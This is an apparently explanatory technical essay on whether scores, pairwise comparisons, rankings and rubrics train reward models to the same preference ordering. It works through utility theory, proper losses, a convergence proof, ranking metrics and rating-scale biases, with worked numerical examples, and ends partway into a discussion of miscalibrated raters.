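# Do scores, pairwise comparisons, rankings and rubrics teach a model the same preference ordering?

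## Four ways to ask for a judgment, and what "the same ordering" means

Many of the things people ask of a language model, such as poems, summaries and advice, can be done better or worse, but no program can check them the way it checks a sum. To make a model better at these tasks, developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask a person, or a second model in the person's place, to judge how good responses are. They then train another model on those judgments to give any new response a number. They use these numbers either to pick the best of several responses or to reward the language model during further training.

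The *judge* is the person or model that gives the judgments. The *scorer*, which most papers call a reward model, is the trained model that gives each response a number. The judge's answers reflect a *utility*, a number for each response that is higher the more the judge prefers it. Nobody observes the utility. Developers see only the judge's answers, which they can ask for in four *formats*: a score for one response, a choice between two, a ranking of several, or a check against a list of criteria.

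*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes checklists to guide others. The system is trained on checklists alone, relying on a proof that every format recovers the same ordering under stated conditions. If those conditions hold, the choice among formats may be a matter of convenience. Whether real judges and real scorers meet them is harder to establish, and it helps to begin with one judge answering all four questions.

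### One judge, four formats

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" Response A explains at some length how to blot the stain, rinse it in cold water and use a wool detergent, and warns against hot water. Response B gives the same steps in a few lines, without the warning. Response C is also short and gives clear steps for using bleach, which ruins wool.

| Format | Question to the judge | Result |
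|---|---|---|
| Pointwise score | How good is this response, from 1 to 7? | A 6, B 5, C 2 |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two is better? | A over B, B over C, A over C |
| Ranking | What is the order of these three, best first? | A, B, C |
| Rubric | Which of these criteria does the response meet? | A 90, B 75, C 25 |

The rubric has four criteria: a treatment that is safe for wool (50 points), a warning against hot water (25), steps in a usable order (15) and brevity (10). A misses only brevity, B misses only the warning, and C meets only the last two criteria, for 25 points.

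A **pointwise score** rates one response on its own. The scale can be as simple as a thumbs up or down, as in the public demos of the research institute Ai2. In *Lecture 8* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings on the side, even though scores look like the most direct route to utility. Cost may be part of the reason. *PaTaRM* (2025), which presents a way to train a scorer of single responses from pairwise data, describes absolute labels as expensive. Ratings can still enter training as pairs. The public dataset UltraFeedback, for example, matches highly rated responses with low-rated ones.

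**Pairwise comparison** is therefore the standard format. The judge sees two responses and picks the better one, sometimes adding by how much. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, used on the public leaderboard Arena, and an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early Claude models. The eight-point scale has no tie, so the judge has to favor one response. Before training, developers usually keep only which response won, not by how much. Arena also sells side-by-side tests to companies, and Lambert reports that its annualized revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell them.

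In a **ranking**, the judge orders several responses at once. Ranking four responses orders six pairs, though the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that providing this extra information places a greater burden on annotators. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt, so that the company could compare their preferences with its written rules for model behaviour. Researchers can interpret the same ranking in several ways. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on fine-tuning models for individual users, uses only the top choice in one analysis, and in another treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those that remain.

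With a **rubric**, the judge assesses a response against separate criteria instead of giving a verdict on the whole. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which each criterion has a weight of zero or more, the judge marks it met or not met, and a weighted total of the marks becomes the reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) allows three marks, "yes", "no" and "part", while *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important and optional ones, with a further class for common pitfalls. Masters and colleagues give an example for a healthcare financial report scored out of 100, including 20 points if the revenue totals match the source, 10 for a professional tone and 5 for a chart or table. Code can check the revenue totals and the chart or table, but the tone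 needs a language model as judge.

Of the four, rubrics are the newest source of training rewards, and developers use them where no program can verify the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports their use for such open-ended questions and also in mathematics, where a right final answer can come from bad reasoning. In medicine, *Rubricon* (2026) trains a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on automatically written rubrics and then grades it on new prompts against criteria that physicians wrote.

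Someone has to decide how to combine the marks on a rubric into a score, and it need not be the judge. In *CoVal*, a dataset from OpenAI (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants first ranked four responses to a prompt, then rated six possible criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could write and rate criteria of their own. To score a response on the full rubric, the team multiplies the average rating of each criterion it meets by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the highest score a response could reach. Before that division, a criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average adds 12 points, while one that a single person rates at 6 adds 6. The team chose the fourth root to give widely rated criteria more weight without letting them dominate the score, and says that other methods may be better.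 A response's rubric score therefore comes from the team's formula, applied to the participants' views about criteria.

### What one format can tell about another

All three comparisons and the ranking can be worked out from the scores 6, 5 and 2, or from the rubric totals, but neither the scores nor the totals can be recovered from the comparisons or the ranking. "A over B" doesn't show whether the judge cared about the warning against hot water or simply liked longer answers, which is why *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls criterion marks the richer kind of label.

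The argument is sound, but it recovers only the comparison that the *rubric* implies. The judge might pick a different winner when shown the two responses side by side. Researchers can investigate this with data like CoVal's, in which the same people both ranked responses and rated criteria.

The format of the judge's answers also does not determine the form of the scorer's output. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, describes two models trained on preference pairs. The first takes a single response and gives it a number, and is trained to score the chosen response above the rejected one. The second takes both responses together and predicts the winner. The developers use the first to guide reinforcement learning and both to evaluate new versions of the chat model. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls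 the first kind a pointwise reward model, even though the judgments it learns from here are pairwise, and the second kind a pairwise reward model. "Pointwise" in the literature may therefore describe either what the judge was asked or what the model outputs. A scorer can also combine two formats. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a scorer to rankings, but the scorer's only information about each response is a set of features drawn from a rubric.

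### What a utility function presupposes

When we speak of the judge's utility, we assume that the judge's preferences meet two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the judge holds one to be at least as good as the other. They are *transitive* if, whenever the judge holds A to be at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, the judge also holds A to be at least as good as C. For a finite set of options, a utility function that represents the preferences exists exactly when both conditions hold.

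Preferences must be transitive to be represented by utilities, because a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would need a utility for A that is greater than itself. Even a careful judge can have such a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 beats box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the others are equally attractive; box 2 beats box 3 on the green ball; box 3 beats box 1 on the blue. A judge who compares responses on accuracy, tone and length could form the same kind of cycle. Indifference can also fail to be transitive. If each of 1,000 cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the one before, nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, though anyone can tell the first cup from the last. Similarly, a long chain of ties between responses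 may start with a good response and end with a poor one.

Completeness fails when the judge has no view on which of two responses is better, which is different from judging them equal. A person may be unable to say whether a blunt, accurate reply to a grieving user is better or worse than a kind, evasive one. Sometimes more thought would settle it, and sometimes accuracy and kindness can't be measured on a common scale. An interface that requires the judge to pick a winner can hide this, because the data look complete even when the judge has no view. Economists who define preference as nothing more than choice guarantee completeness in the same way.

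Philosophers have a well-known argument that preferences *ought* to be transitive. A stamp collector with cyclic preferences over three stamps, who will pay ten cents for each swap she likes, can end up with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. This argument is about how a rational person would choose, but a developer needs to know how the people giving the labels actually choose. Lambert lists four conditions behind the classical theory of utility and holds that essentially none of them is true of human feedback, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be cyclic when the options are complex. An ordering needs only two of these conditions, completeness and transitivity; the other two concern gambles.

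A scorer that gives each response its own number satisfies both conditions because the ordering of numbers does. If it is trained on a judge whose preferences are circular, it will still rank the responses from best to worst, and that ranking will fail to reflect at least one of the judge's preferences.

### Three senses of "the same"

The judge's scores for the three wine-stain responses were 6, 5 and 2, and the rubric totals were 90, 75 and 25. Both put A above B and B above C, so they agree in *ordering*, meaning which response ranks above which, regardless of how far apart they are.

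A stricter sense requires the same differences up to scale, meaning that you can turn one set of numbers into the other by multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Multiplying the scores by 15 gives 90, 75 and 30. The first two match the rubric, but the rubric gave C only 25, so the two sets narrowly fail this test. The strictest sense requires the numbers themselves to be equal, and here they are far apart.

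These senses correspond to how much meaning a utility function's numbers carry. If the function represents only an ordering, any change to the numbers that keeps the order represents the judge equally well. Giving meaning to the distances between the numbers requires more information about the judge, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, following Frank Ramsey, got from gambles. For example, the scores 6, 5 and 2 place B three quarters of the way up from C to A. This reflects the judge's preferences, and not just how the judge uses a seven-point scale, only if the judge is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of A and a one-quarter chance of C. None of the four formats includes such a question. Even with the gambles, the zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, so equality of the numbers themselves gives no further information about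 what the judge prefers.

Whether the four formats teach a scorer the same thing is therefore mainly a question about ordering. Only the ordering matters in *best-of-n selection*, a common use of a scorer in which a system draws n responses to a prompt, scores each and keeps the one with the highest score. Two scorers that order the responses the same way will keep the same one, even if their scores differ. The sizes of the differences in utility also matter when a system averages rewards over many responses, as reinforcement learning does.

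For a scorer, the ordering that matters is over the *candidate set*, the responses to one prompt that the scorer will have to order when it is in use. Masters and colleagues call a scorer ordinally equivalent to the judge's utility if it puts one response above another exactly when the utility does, for any responses that the system actually produces. A scorer that separates two responses of equal utility does not meet this definition, because it has added a preference that the judge does not have.

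The restriction to actual responses matters because a scorer can match the judge's ordering on one set of responses but not on another. To order A, B and C, it only needs to tell wool-safe advice from bleach and notice a missing warning. Success on those three is weak evidence that it would put eight polished variants of A from a stronger model in the judge's order.

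## The conditions under which all formats must agree

If a judge's scores, comparisons and rankings all come from a single utility, a scorer trained on enough data in any one of these formats should learn that utility's ordering. Masters and colleagues prove this in an appendix for a scorer with unlimited data, under three assumptions they call coverage, realizability and properness. The proof is short, but it uses three terms that need explaining first (target, link and strictly proper loss).

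### Target, link and loss

Judges are inconsistent. The same person may give a response 7 one week and 5 the next, or may, one time in four, pick the response they usually like less. A scorer can't predict every answer, so it is trained to predict an average, called the *target*. For scores, the target is the mean score a response would get if the judge rated it many times. For comparisons, it is the probability that the judge picks one response over the other.

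The *link* is the function that turns the scorer's numbers into a prediction of the target. For comparisons, the usual link is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the scorer gives A 1.3 and B 0.3, the difference is 1, and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the predicted chance that A wins is 73%. Mean scores need no conversion, because the scorer's number can itself be the prediction.

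During training, a *loss* penalizes predictions that fit the judge's answers badly. A loss is *strictly proper* if its average is smallest only when the prediction equals the target. *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules* (Resin, 2023) uses this term only for predictions of a whole probability distribution, and calls a loss *strictly consistent* if it has the same property for predictions of a summary such as the mean. Masters and colleagues use "strictly proper" for both.

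Squared error is strictly proper for a mean. Suppose the judge's scores for a response have mean m, and the scorer predicts t. The average squared error is then

variance of the scores + (m − t)².

The scorer can't change the variance, and the other term is zero only when t equals m. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, use the same identity for yes-or-no outcomes, where the mean is the probability of a yes.

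The ordering can depend on the loss even when the judge, the format and the data are the same. A scorer that minimizes squared error learns the mean rating, while one that minimizes absolute error learns the median. If a judge rates A three times as 7, 7 and 3, and rates B as 6 all three times, squared error leads to scores of 5.67 for A and 6 for B, so B comes first. Absolute error leads to 7 for A and 6 for B, so A comes first.

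For comparisons the usual choice is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to the outcome that occurred. If A really beats B with probability p and the scorer predicts q, the average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of the average loss with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the only minimum is at q = p. When p is 0.73, a prediction of 0.73 has an average loss of 0.58. A hedged prediction of 0.5 raises the loss to 0.69, and an overconfident prediction of 0.9 raises it to 0.70.

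### The theorem and its proof

*Coverage* means that the training responses come from the same sampling procedure as the candidates the scorer will judge in use. *Realizability* means that some setting of the scorer's parameters makes its predictions, after the link, equal to the target for all of those candidates. *Strict properness* means that only predictions equal to the format's target minimize the expected loss.

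Masters and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, any setting of the scorer that reaches the lowest possible average loss matches the target on every candidate, except perhaps in zero-probability cases. If the target strictly increases with utility (or with the difference in utility) and the link does the same with the scorer's numbers, the scorer and the utility give the same ordering.

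On a single question to the judge, such as whether A is better than B, the judge's inconsistency makes some loss unavoidable. Because the loss is strictly proper, the scorer reaches this minimum only by predicting the target exactly, and any other prediction adds excess loss.

The scorer's average loss over all the training questions is the average unavoidable loss plus the average excess. Because the excess is never negative, its average can be zero only if it is zero on every question, again leaving aside cases of zero probability. A scorer with zero average excess therefore matches the target on every question.

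Realizability guarantees that at least one setting of the scorer has no excess loss, so the lowest possible average loss is the unavoidable part alone. Any other setting that reaches this minimum must also have no excess loss, so it must match the target everywhere. Without realizability, the setting with the lowest average loss might be wrong on one question because correcting that error would cause a bigger one on another.

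The last step goes from targets to ordering. For comparisons, Masters and colleagues take the target to be σ(β(U(A) − U(B))), where U is the utility and β is a positive number that is larger for a more consistent judge. Write g(A) and g(B) for the scorer's numbers. If the prediction matches the target, then

σ(g(A) − g(B)) = σ(β(U(A) − U(B))).

The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so g(A) − g(B) must equal β(U(A) − U(B)). Because β is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so the scorer gives A a higher score than B exactly when A has higher utility.

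### Scores, comparisons and choices from a list

The appendix has a table with three formats:

| Format | Judge's answer | Target | Prediction from the scorer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | a rating of A | mean rating of A | g(A) | squared error |
| Pairwise | the winner of A and B | σ(β(U(A) − U(B))) | σ(g(A) − g(B)) | log loss |
| Listwise | the best response in a list | exp(βU(A)) divided by the sum of exp(βU) over the list | exp(g(A)/τ) divided by the sum of exp(g/τ) over the list | log loss |

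The constant τ, called a temperature, sets the scale of the scorer's numbers.

The pairwise target is the **Bradley–Terry model**. Written as a ratio, the probability that A beats B is

exp(βU(A)) / (exp(βU(A)) + exp(βU(B))).

A judge can have a utility without following this formula, because the logistic curve is an additional assumption about the judge's noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula as a special case of a more general model of rewards, but needs specific assumptions about how those rewards are distributed to do so.

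The listwise target in the table extends the ratio to more than two responses, but it covers only a single pick, not the rankings discussed in the main text. The **Plackett–Luce model** covers rankings by treating each one as a series of picks from the responses that remain. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is the probability of picking A from all three times the probability of picking B from B and C. The log loss for a ranking is the sum of the log losses for its picks, so the proof also applies to rankings as long as the judge makes every pick by the same rule.

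For example, if the three wine-stain responses have utilities of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and β is 1, the exponentials of those utilities are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| A or B? | A wins with probability 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73 |
| B or C? | B wins with probability 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73 |
| A or C? | A wins with probability 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88 |
| Which of the three is best? | A 0.67, B 0.24, C 0.09 |
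| What is the full ranking? | A, B, C with probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49 |

The ranking A, B, C is the most likely of the six possible rankings, while the exact reverse has a probability of 0.02. The probabilities from any two of the three pairwise comparisons are enough to calculate the gaps between the responses. The logarithm of 0.73 / 0.27 is 1, so A is one point above B, and B is one point above C for the same reason. The shares 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give the same gaps. A less consistent judge, with β at 0.5, would pick A over B only 62% of the time, which would halve the calculated gaps without changing the ordering.

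The utilities don't determine the ratings, because the table has no formula that connects the two. Suppose the mean ratings are 6.5, 6 and 3. The scorer learns these numbers, and the ordering is again A, B, C, but the step from A to B is much smaller than the step from B to C, whereas the two steps were equal in the comparison data.

So even where the theorem applies in full, the formats can teach different distances between scores. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of ambiguity in general and finds that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data, and that the kind of data determines which ones. Comparisons, for example, can't distinguish scores of 2, 1 and 0 from scores of 12, 11 and 10. Different distances don't affect best-of-n selection,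 but they can affect averaged rewards.

### What the targets take for granted

The pairwise and listwise targets contain the same U. Masters and colleagues assume that each format reflects one utility through a strictly increasing function, and prove that training then preserves the ordering. Whether a judge applies the same utility to different questions is an empirical matter that no choice of loss can settle.

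Of the two replies to a grieving user, one is blunt and accurate and the other is kind and evasive. A judge who sees them one at a time might give the kind reply a mean score of 5.8 and the blunt one 5.2. The same judge might pick the blunt reply in 65% of side-by-side comparisons, because the evasion stands out only when the replies are seen together. One scorer can match the mean scores perfectly, and another can match the comparison rates perfectly. Coverage, realizability and strict properness hold in both cases, yet the two scorers order the replies in opposite ways.

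The pointwise row needs a further assumption because its target is a mean rating, which isn't defined in terms of U. The mean rating must be the same strictly increasing function of utility for every response. A scale with a top mark can violate this, because two excellent responses of different utility may both receive that mark.

The case for agreement is weakest for rubrics. In the main text, Masters and colleagues list rubric-based evaluations among the kinds of "strictly proper" supervision that recover the same ordering, but their table has no row for them. A rubric also can't be strictly proper by itself, because strict propriety is a property of a loss in relation to a target. The missing row could use the average weighted total as the target, the scorer's own number as the prediction and squared error as the loss. The proof would then show that the scorer learns the average total.

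The proof can't show that the total rises with the judge's utility. In the wine-stain rubric, a rude version of B would earn the same 75 points as B, although a judge who minds rudeness would prefer B. Adding a criterion for politeness could fix this, but there are preferences that no weighted rubric can express, however many criteria it has.

### When the scorer can't match the target

Realizability requires the scorer to be a large enough neural network and the judge's answers to fit the pattern that the link assumes. Suppose a judge picks A over B in 60% of comparisons, B over C in 95%, and A over C in 70%. These preferences contain no cycle, and A is clearly first. Under Bradley–Terry, however, the first two percentages determine the third, which would have to be 97%. No scorer that gives each response a single number can match all three percentages through the logistic link.

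The trained scores are then a compromise. If the three pairs come up equally often, log loss is lowest when the scores are about 1.51 for A, 1.59 for B and 0 for C. The scorer puts B first, though the judge prefers A to B. The best Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate, and B's is slightly higher than A's, at 67.5% against 65%, because B beats C more often than A does.

The compromise also depends on how often the developer collects each pair. If A were compared with B ten times as often as either was compared with C, the same loss would put A first. When realizability holds, it is enough for every pair to appear in training, but when it fails, the frequency of each pair can change the ordering.

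*Preference-based Centrality and Ranking in General Metric Spaces* (2026) deliberately uses such a compromise. It fits a Bradley–Terry form with a strictly proper loss to comparisons that may be cyclic, to get one coherent ordering. This is a reasonable way to summarize comparisons, as long as nobody mistakes the summary for a utility the judge already had.

Coverage also limits the result. Masters and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only for the candidates the sampling procedure produces, and that changing the number of candidates, the temperature or the sampler can change the scorer's behavior. Reinforcement learning routinely makes such a change, because the language model writes different responses as it learns from the scorer. After enough of this, the scorer may be ordering text unlike anything in its training data.

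Real training runs also end with a higher loss than the lowest possible one, which can change the ordering a model learns. For scores, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a low squared error on single responses limits the error in ordering pairs. To reverse two responses whose mean scores differ by d, the scorer's errors on them must add up to at least d, so the squared errors must add up to at least d²/2. This minimum is 0.5 for means of 6 and 5, but only 0.005 for means of 6 and 5.9, so two well-trained scorers are most likely to disagree about the order of close pairs.

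### Losses and measures that are not strictly proper

The theorem shows that a strictly proper loss is sufficient. It isn't necessary, because a scorer can get the ordering right without matching the target.

Zero-one loss, which counts wrong predictions, is the simplest example. As Resin explains, it recovers only the most likely outcome, but that is enough to order two responses. If A beats B 73% of the time, predictions of 51% and 99% for A both put A first and do equally well.

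In the example with win rates of 60%, 95% and 70%, zero-one loss even gives a better ordering than log loss. It selects A, B, C, which agrees with the majority in every pair and so makes the fewest wrong predictions, while log loss puts B first. Zero-one loss is hard to train with because a small change in the scores usually leaves it unchanged, but the example shows that strict properness guarantees the correct ordering only when combined with realizability.

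*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) builds on the same idea, which it calls order consistency. A reward model used to select responses only needs to put them in the same order as the true reward would. The paper concludes that methods that predict winners more accurately may improve a reward model even if they don't give calibrated probabilities.

*Normalized discounted cumulative gain*, or NDCG, is a measure of ranking quality that is higher when the more valuable responses are nearer the top. Each response's value is multiplied by a discount of 1 / log₂(position + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. NDCG is the sum of these results divided by the sum for the best possible order. With values of 2, 1 and 0, the order A, B, C has a sum of 2.63 and an NDCG of 1. Swapping B and C lowers the NDCG to 0.95, swapping A and B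 lowers it to 0.86, and reversing the whole order lowers it to 0.62.

NDCG is the same for all scorers that produce the same order (*A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, 2013). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 get the same NDCG as scores of 200, 1 and −5. NDCG therefore can't be strictly proper for a probability or a mean, since wrong predictions that put the items in the right order still get the maximum NDCG.

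Prati and Johari consider items that each turn out to be relevant or not, and take the correct order to be by probability of relevance. They prove that this order is always among the best for the total before normalization, provided that the scorer gives no ties. After normalization, another order can score higher. Suppose that X alone is relevant with probability 0.45, Y and Z are both relevant with probability 0.54, and Y alone is relevant with probability 0.01. The correct order is Y (0.55), Z (0.54), X (0.45), and its expected NDCG is 0.775. The order X, Y, Z has a higher expected NDCG, 0.83, because putting X first gives the full score whenever X is the only relevant item.

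The example needs responses whose quality is dependent, as it is for Y and Z. Dependence also matters for *AUC*, the share of good–bad pairs in which the good response has the higher score. Prati and Johari show that ordering by probability maximizes the expected AUC if each response is good or bad independently of the others. With dependence, this still holds for two or three responses, but they show that for four or more, a wrong order can have the highest expected AUC. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) takes the ordering as the target and proves that AUC is strictly proper for it when outcomes are independent or the number of good ones is fixed. A measure can therefore be right for learning an order even if it is useless for learning probabilities.

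*Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) compares the measures for items that are either relevant or irrelevant, and finds that AUC and NDCG have the same optimal orderings. Pointwise accuracy doesn't determine an ordering, because a model that classifies every response correctly as good or bad can still arrange the good ones in any order. AUC and NDCG also differ when an ordering is close to optimal but not optimal. If only one of 100 responses is good and the scorer puts it third, the AUC is 0.98, because 97 of the 99 pairs of good and bad responses are in the right order. The NDCG is 0.5, and best-of-n selection returns a bad response.

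### The experiment with learned rubrics

Masters and colleagues test their system on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic work assignments that produce files such as spreadsheets and reports. Of the 219 tasks they keep, they train on 175 and hold out 44. Expert annotators wrote a "gold" rubric for each task, with 2,601 criteria in all. A language model checks about three quarters of the criteria, and code checks the rest.

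For each task, a small model, Qwen3-8B, asks a simulated client some questions and writes its own rubric. A larger model, GPT-5, then does the work using that rubric as a guide. The small model is first trained to imitate example conversations and rubrics. Reinforcement learning then rewards it when GPT-5's work scores well on the gold rubric, and penalizes it for long questioning and costly checks.

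To test the ordering, the researchers take eight outputs per held-out task, order them by the learned rubric, and compute NDCG@8, which counts the first eight positions (here, all of them), with the gold rubric's totals as the values. The average is 0.80 for a rubric the untrained model writes without any conversation, 0.81 after imitation and 0.87 after reinforcement learning.

The rise is encouraging, but 0.87 is less impressive than it looks. If the eight gold totals were evenly spaced from 0.9 down to 0.2, a random order would average 0.87, and the reverse of the correct order would still get 0.73. The actual totals must have had a different spread, and the published results don't include a random order for comparison. Each system also generated its own eight outputs, so the three averages come from different candidate sets. The average number of swaps among the top candidates fell only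 slightly, from 2.20 to 2.13 per task, and no system reproduced the gold rubric's top three perfectly. On operational tasks, NDCG fell by 8.1%.

The selection results are better evidence that the learned rubrics order outputs usefully. After reinforcement learning, a single output scores an average of 0.62 on the gold rubric. Using the system's own rubric to select the best of eight outputs raises the average to about 0.74, while random selection would leave it at 0.62. With the gold rubric as the guide, the average rises from 0.70 to 0.81, a similar gain.

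But the experiment only compares rubrics with each other. Masters and colleagues define the utility as the gold rubric's total and measure how well another rubric reproduces it. They rely on the theorem to argue that training on rubrics alone loses no generality. This assumes that the experts, comparing two finished reports side by side, would prefer the one with the higher total. The experiment includes no such comparisons, and no rankings or overall scores from the experts.

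The training also differs, because the theorem concerns a scorer that minimizes a strictly proper loss, whereas the rubric writer learns by reinforcement from the gold totals of the work it guides. Masters and colleagues acknowledge this difference and treat the two separately. To test their claim directly, annotators would have to compare pairs of outputs from the 44 held-out tasks without seeing the rubric, and researchers would then count how often the preferred output also had the higher gold total.

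## Collecting scores one response at a time

To collect pointwise scores, a developer chooses a scale, say 1 to 5, and anchors it by describing what each point means. A 5 might be "correct, complete and usable as it stands", and a 3 "correct, but with an important omission". Judges then score each response several times, and the scoring model learns to predict the average score by minimizing squared error.

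With enough data, training on individual scores recovers the ordering of the mean *recorded* scores. This matches the ordering of utility only if the mean score always rises with utility, a condition that a rating scale can easily break.

### How a cap reverses two responses

Suppose a judge scores responses on a scale that stops at 5. Half the time the judge thinks response A deserves a 4, and half the time an 8, perhaps because the judge only sometimes finds its joke funny. The judge always thinks response B deserves a 5. Since the judge can't record an 8 for A, they enter a 5.

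| Response | Worth to the judge | Mean worth | Recorded scores | Mean recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 or 8 | 6 | 4 or 5 | 4.5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A is better on average, but the scorer learns to put B first. The cap can tie two individual judgments but never reverse their order. The order reverses when the scores are averaged, because the cap lowers the high opinions of A and leaves the low ones unchanged. Collecting more scores doesn't correct this and makes the scorer more likely to put B first.

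Economists have met the same problem in surveys of happiness. In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2014) ask when answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy" can be used to compare two groups' averages. The ordering of the averages stays the same under every increasing relabelling of the scale only if one group has *first-order stochastic dominance* over the other, meaning that at every threshold it has at least as large a share above. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is more often above 6 and B is more often above 4.5.

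In one of their examples, 20% of group A are very happy, 25% are pretty happy and 55% are not too happy. In group B, the shares are 15%, 30% and 55%. Scoring the answers 2, 1 and 0 gives A the higher average, 0.65 to 0.60. But if happiness follows a normal curve in each group, with its own mean and spread, the same answers give B the higher mean, −0.14 to −0.18. A's answers imply a wider spread, which lowers its mean because more than half the group is below the cutoff for "pretty happy".

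Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show such inversions in the kind of rating data psychologists use. They find that averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem, and that no method that treats the ratings as ordinary numbers can reliably detect it. They recommend *ordered-probit* models, which assume that opinions follow a normal curve and estimate the cutoffs between ratings. Bond and Lang's argument applies to these models too, because an exponential rescaling of happiness fits the answers equally well and can reverse the means. An ordered-probit model is still a useful check, because if it and the plain averages order two responses differently, the scores alone aren't enough to determine which is better.

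Another option is to compare medians, which *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?* (Chen, Oparina and colleagues, 2019) proposes for happiness data. If A were worth 8 on 60% of occasions, its mean recorded score would be 4.6, still below B's, but its median recorded score would be 5, equal to B's. A cap can make two medians equal but can't reverse their order. Comparing medians produces more ties, though, because medians of whole-number scores take few values.

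If the judge's utility is only an ordering, there is no reason to summarise A's 4 and 8 by their mean, 6. Which response has the higher mean depends on the arbitrary choice of scale, with or without a cap.

### Coarse scales

A judge who must use whole numbers will give a 4 to a response worth 3.6 and also to one worth 4.4. If the judge is perfectly consistent, asking again won't show which is better, because both will get a 4 every time.

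An inconsistent judge is more informative here. Suppose the judge's opinion varies around 3.6 for the weaker response and 4.4 for the better one, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The weaker response then sometimes gets a 3 and the better one sometimes gets a 5, and over many ratings they average about 3.60 and 4.38. Repeated scoring can separate responses that tie on a single score, but only if the judge's scores vary.

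A finer scale is the obvious remedy, but the evidence is not very clear on which scale to use. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 when the scores are identical. Agreement was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100, and they concluded that 0–5 gives the best alignment overall.

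But Li and colleagues allowed fractions on all three scales, so their result is about the range of numbers, not how many answers a judge can choose from. The intraclass correlation also falls when one group scores higher than the other, even if both order the responses the same way. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 0–10 did best. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also find that the best range changes with the judge and the dataset, so I would not reuse a scale in a new project without a pilot.

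### Raters who use the scale differently

A strict rater's 2 may mean the same as a lenient rater's 4. This matters little if both raters score every response, but if they score different responses, the ones scored by the lenient rater get an unearned advantage.

Random assignment helps when raters agree about the responses and differ only in how they use the scale. If each rater's scores also rise strictly with utility, so does the average over the whole pool. With enough randomly assigned ratings on a bounded scale, the mean scores will then put the responses in the right order.

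With fewer ratings, developers may try to correct each rater's scores. The simplest method subtracts the rater's average from each score, and a more elaborate one also divides by the spread of the rater's scores. Both can erase real differences in quality. If one rater gets three good responses and scores them 6, 6 and 7, while another gets three poor ones and scores them 2, 2 and 3, subtracting the averages makes the two sets identical. John Langford, program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, reported that normalizing reviewers' scores there was generally "significantly harmful". It is safer to have every rater score a few of the same reference responses and to estimate leniency from those scores.

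Drift is the same problem within one rater. Someone who becomes half a point stricter over an afternoon will undervalue later responses, and if all of one model's responses come before another's, the drift will look like a difference between the models. Li and colleagues shuffled the items within each session to reduce anchoring and fatigue. Shuffling spreads the effect of drift evenly over the responses, though the rater may still drift.

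### Do miscalibrated scores carry more than a ranking?

Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that keeping only the order in which each rater placed the responses discards usable information, even if raters' scales are arbitrary.

Their simplest case has two items and two reviewers, with each reviewer scoring one item at random. Each reviewer's score is a strictly increasing function of the item's true value, but the functions are unknown and an adversary may choose them. Because each reviewer sees only one item, there are no rankings, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right half the time.

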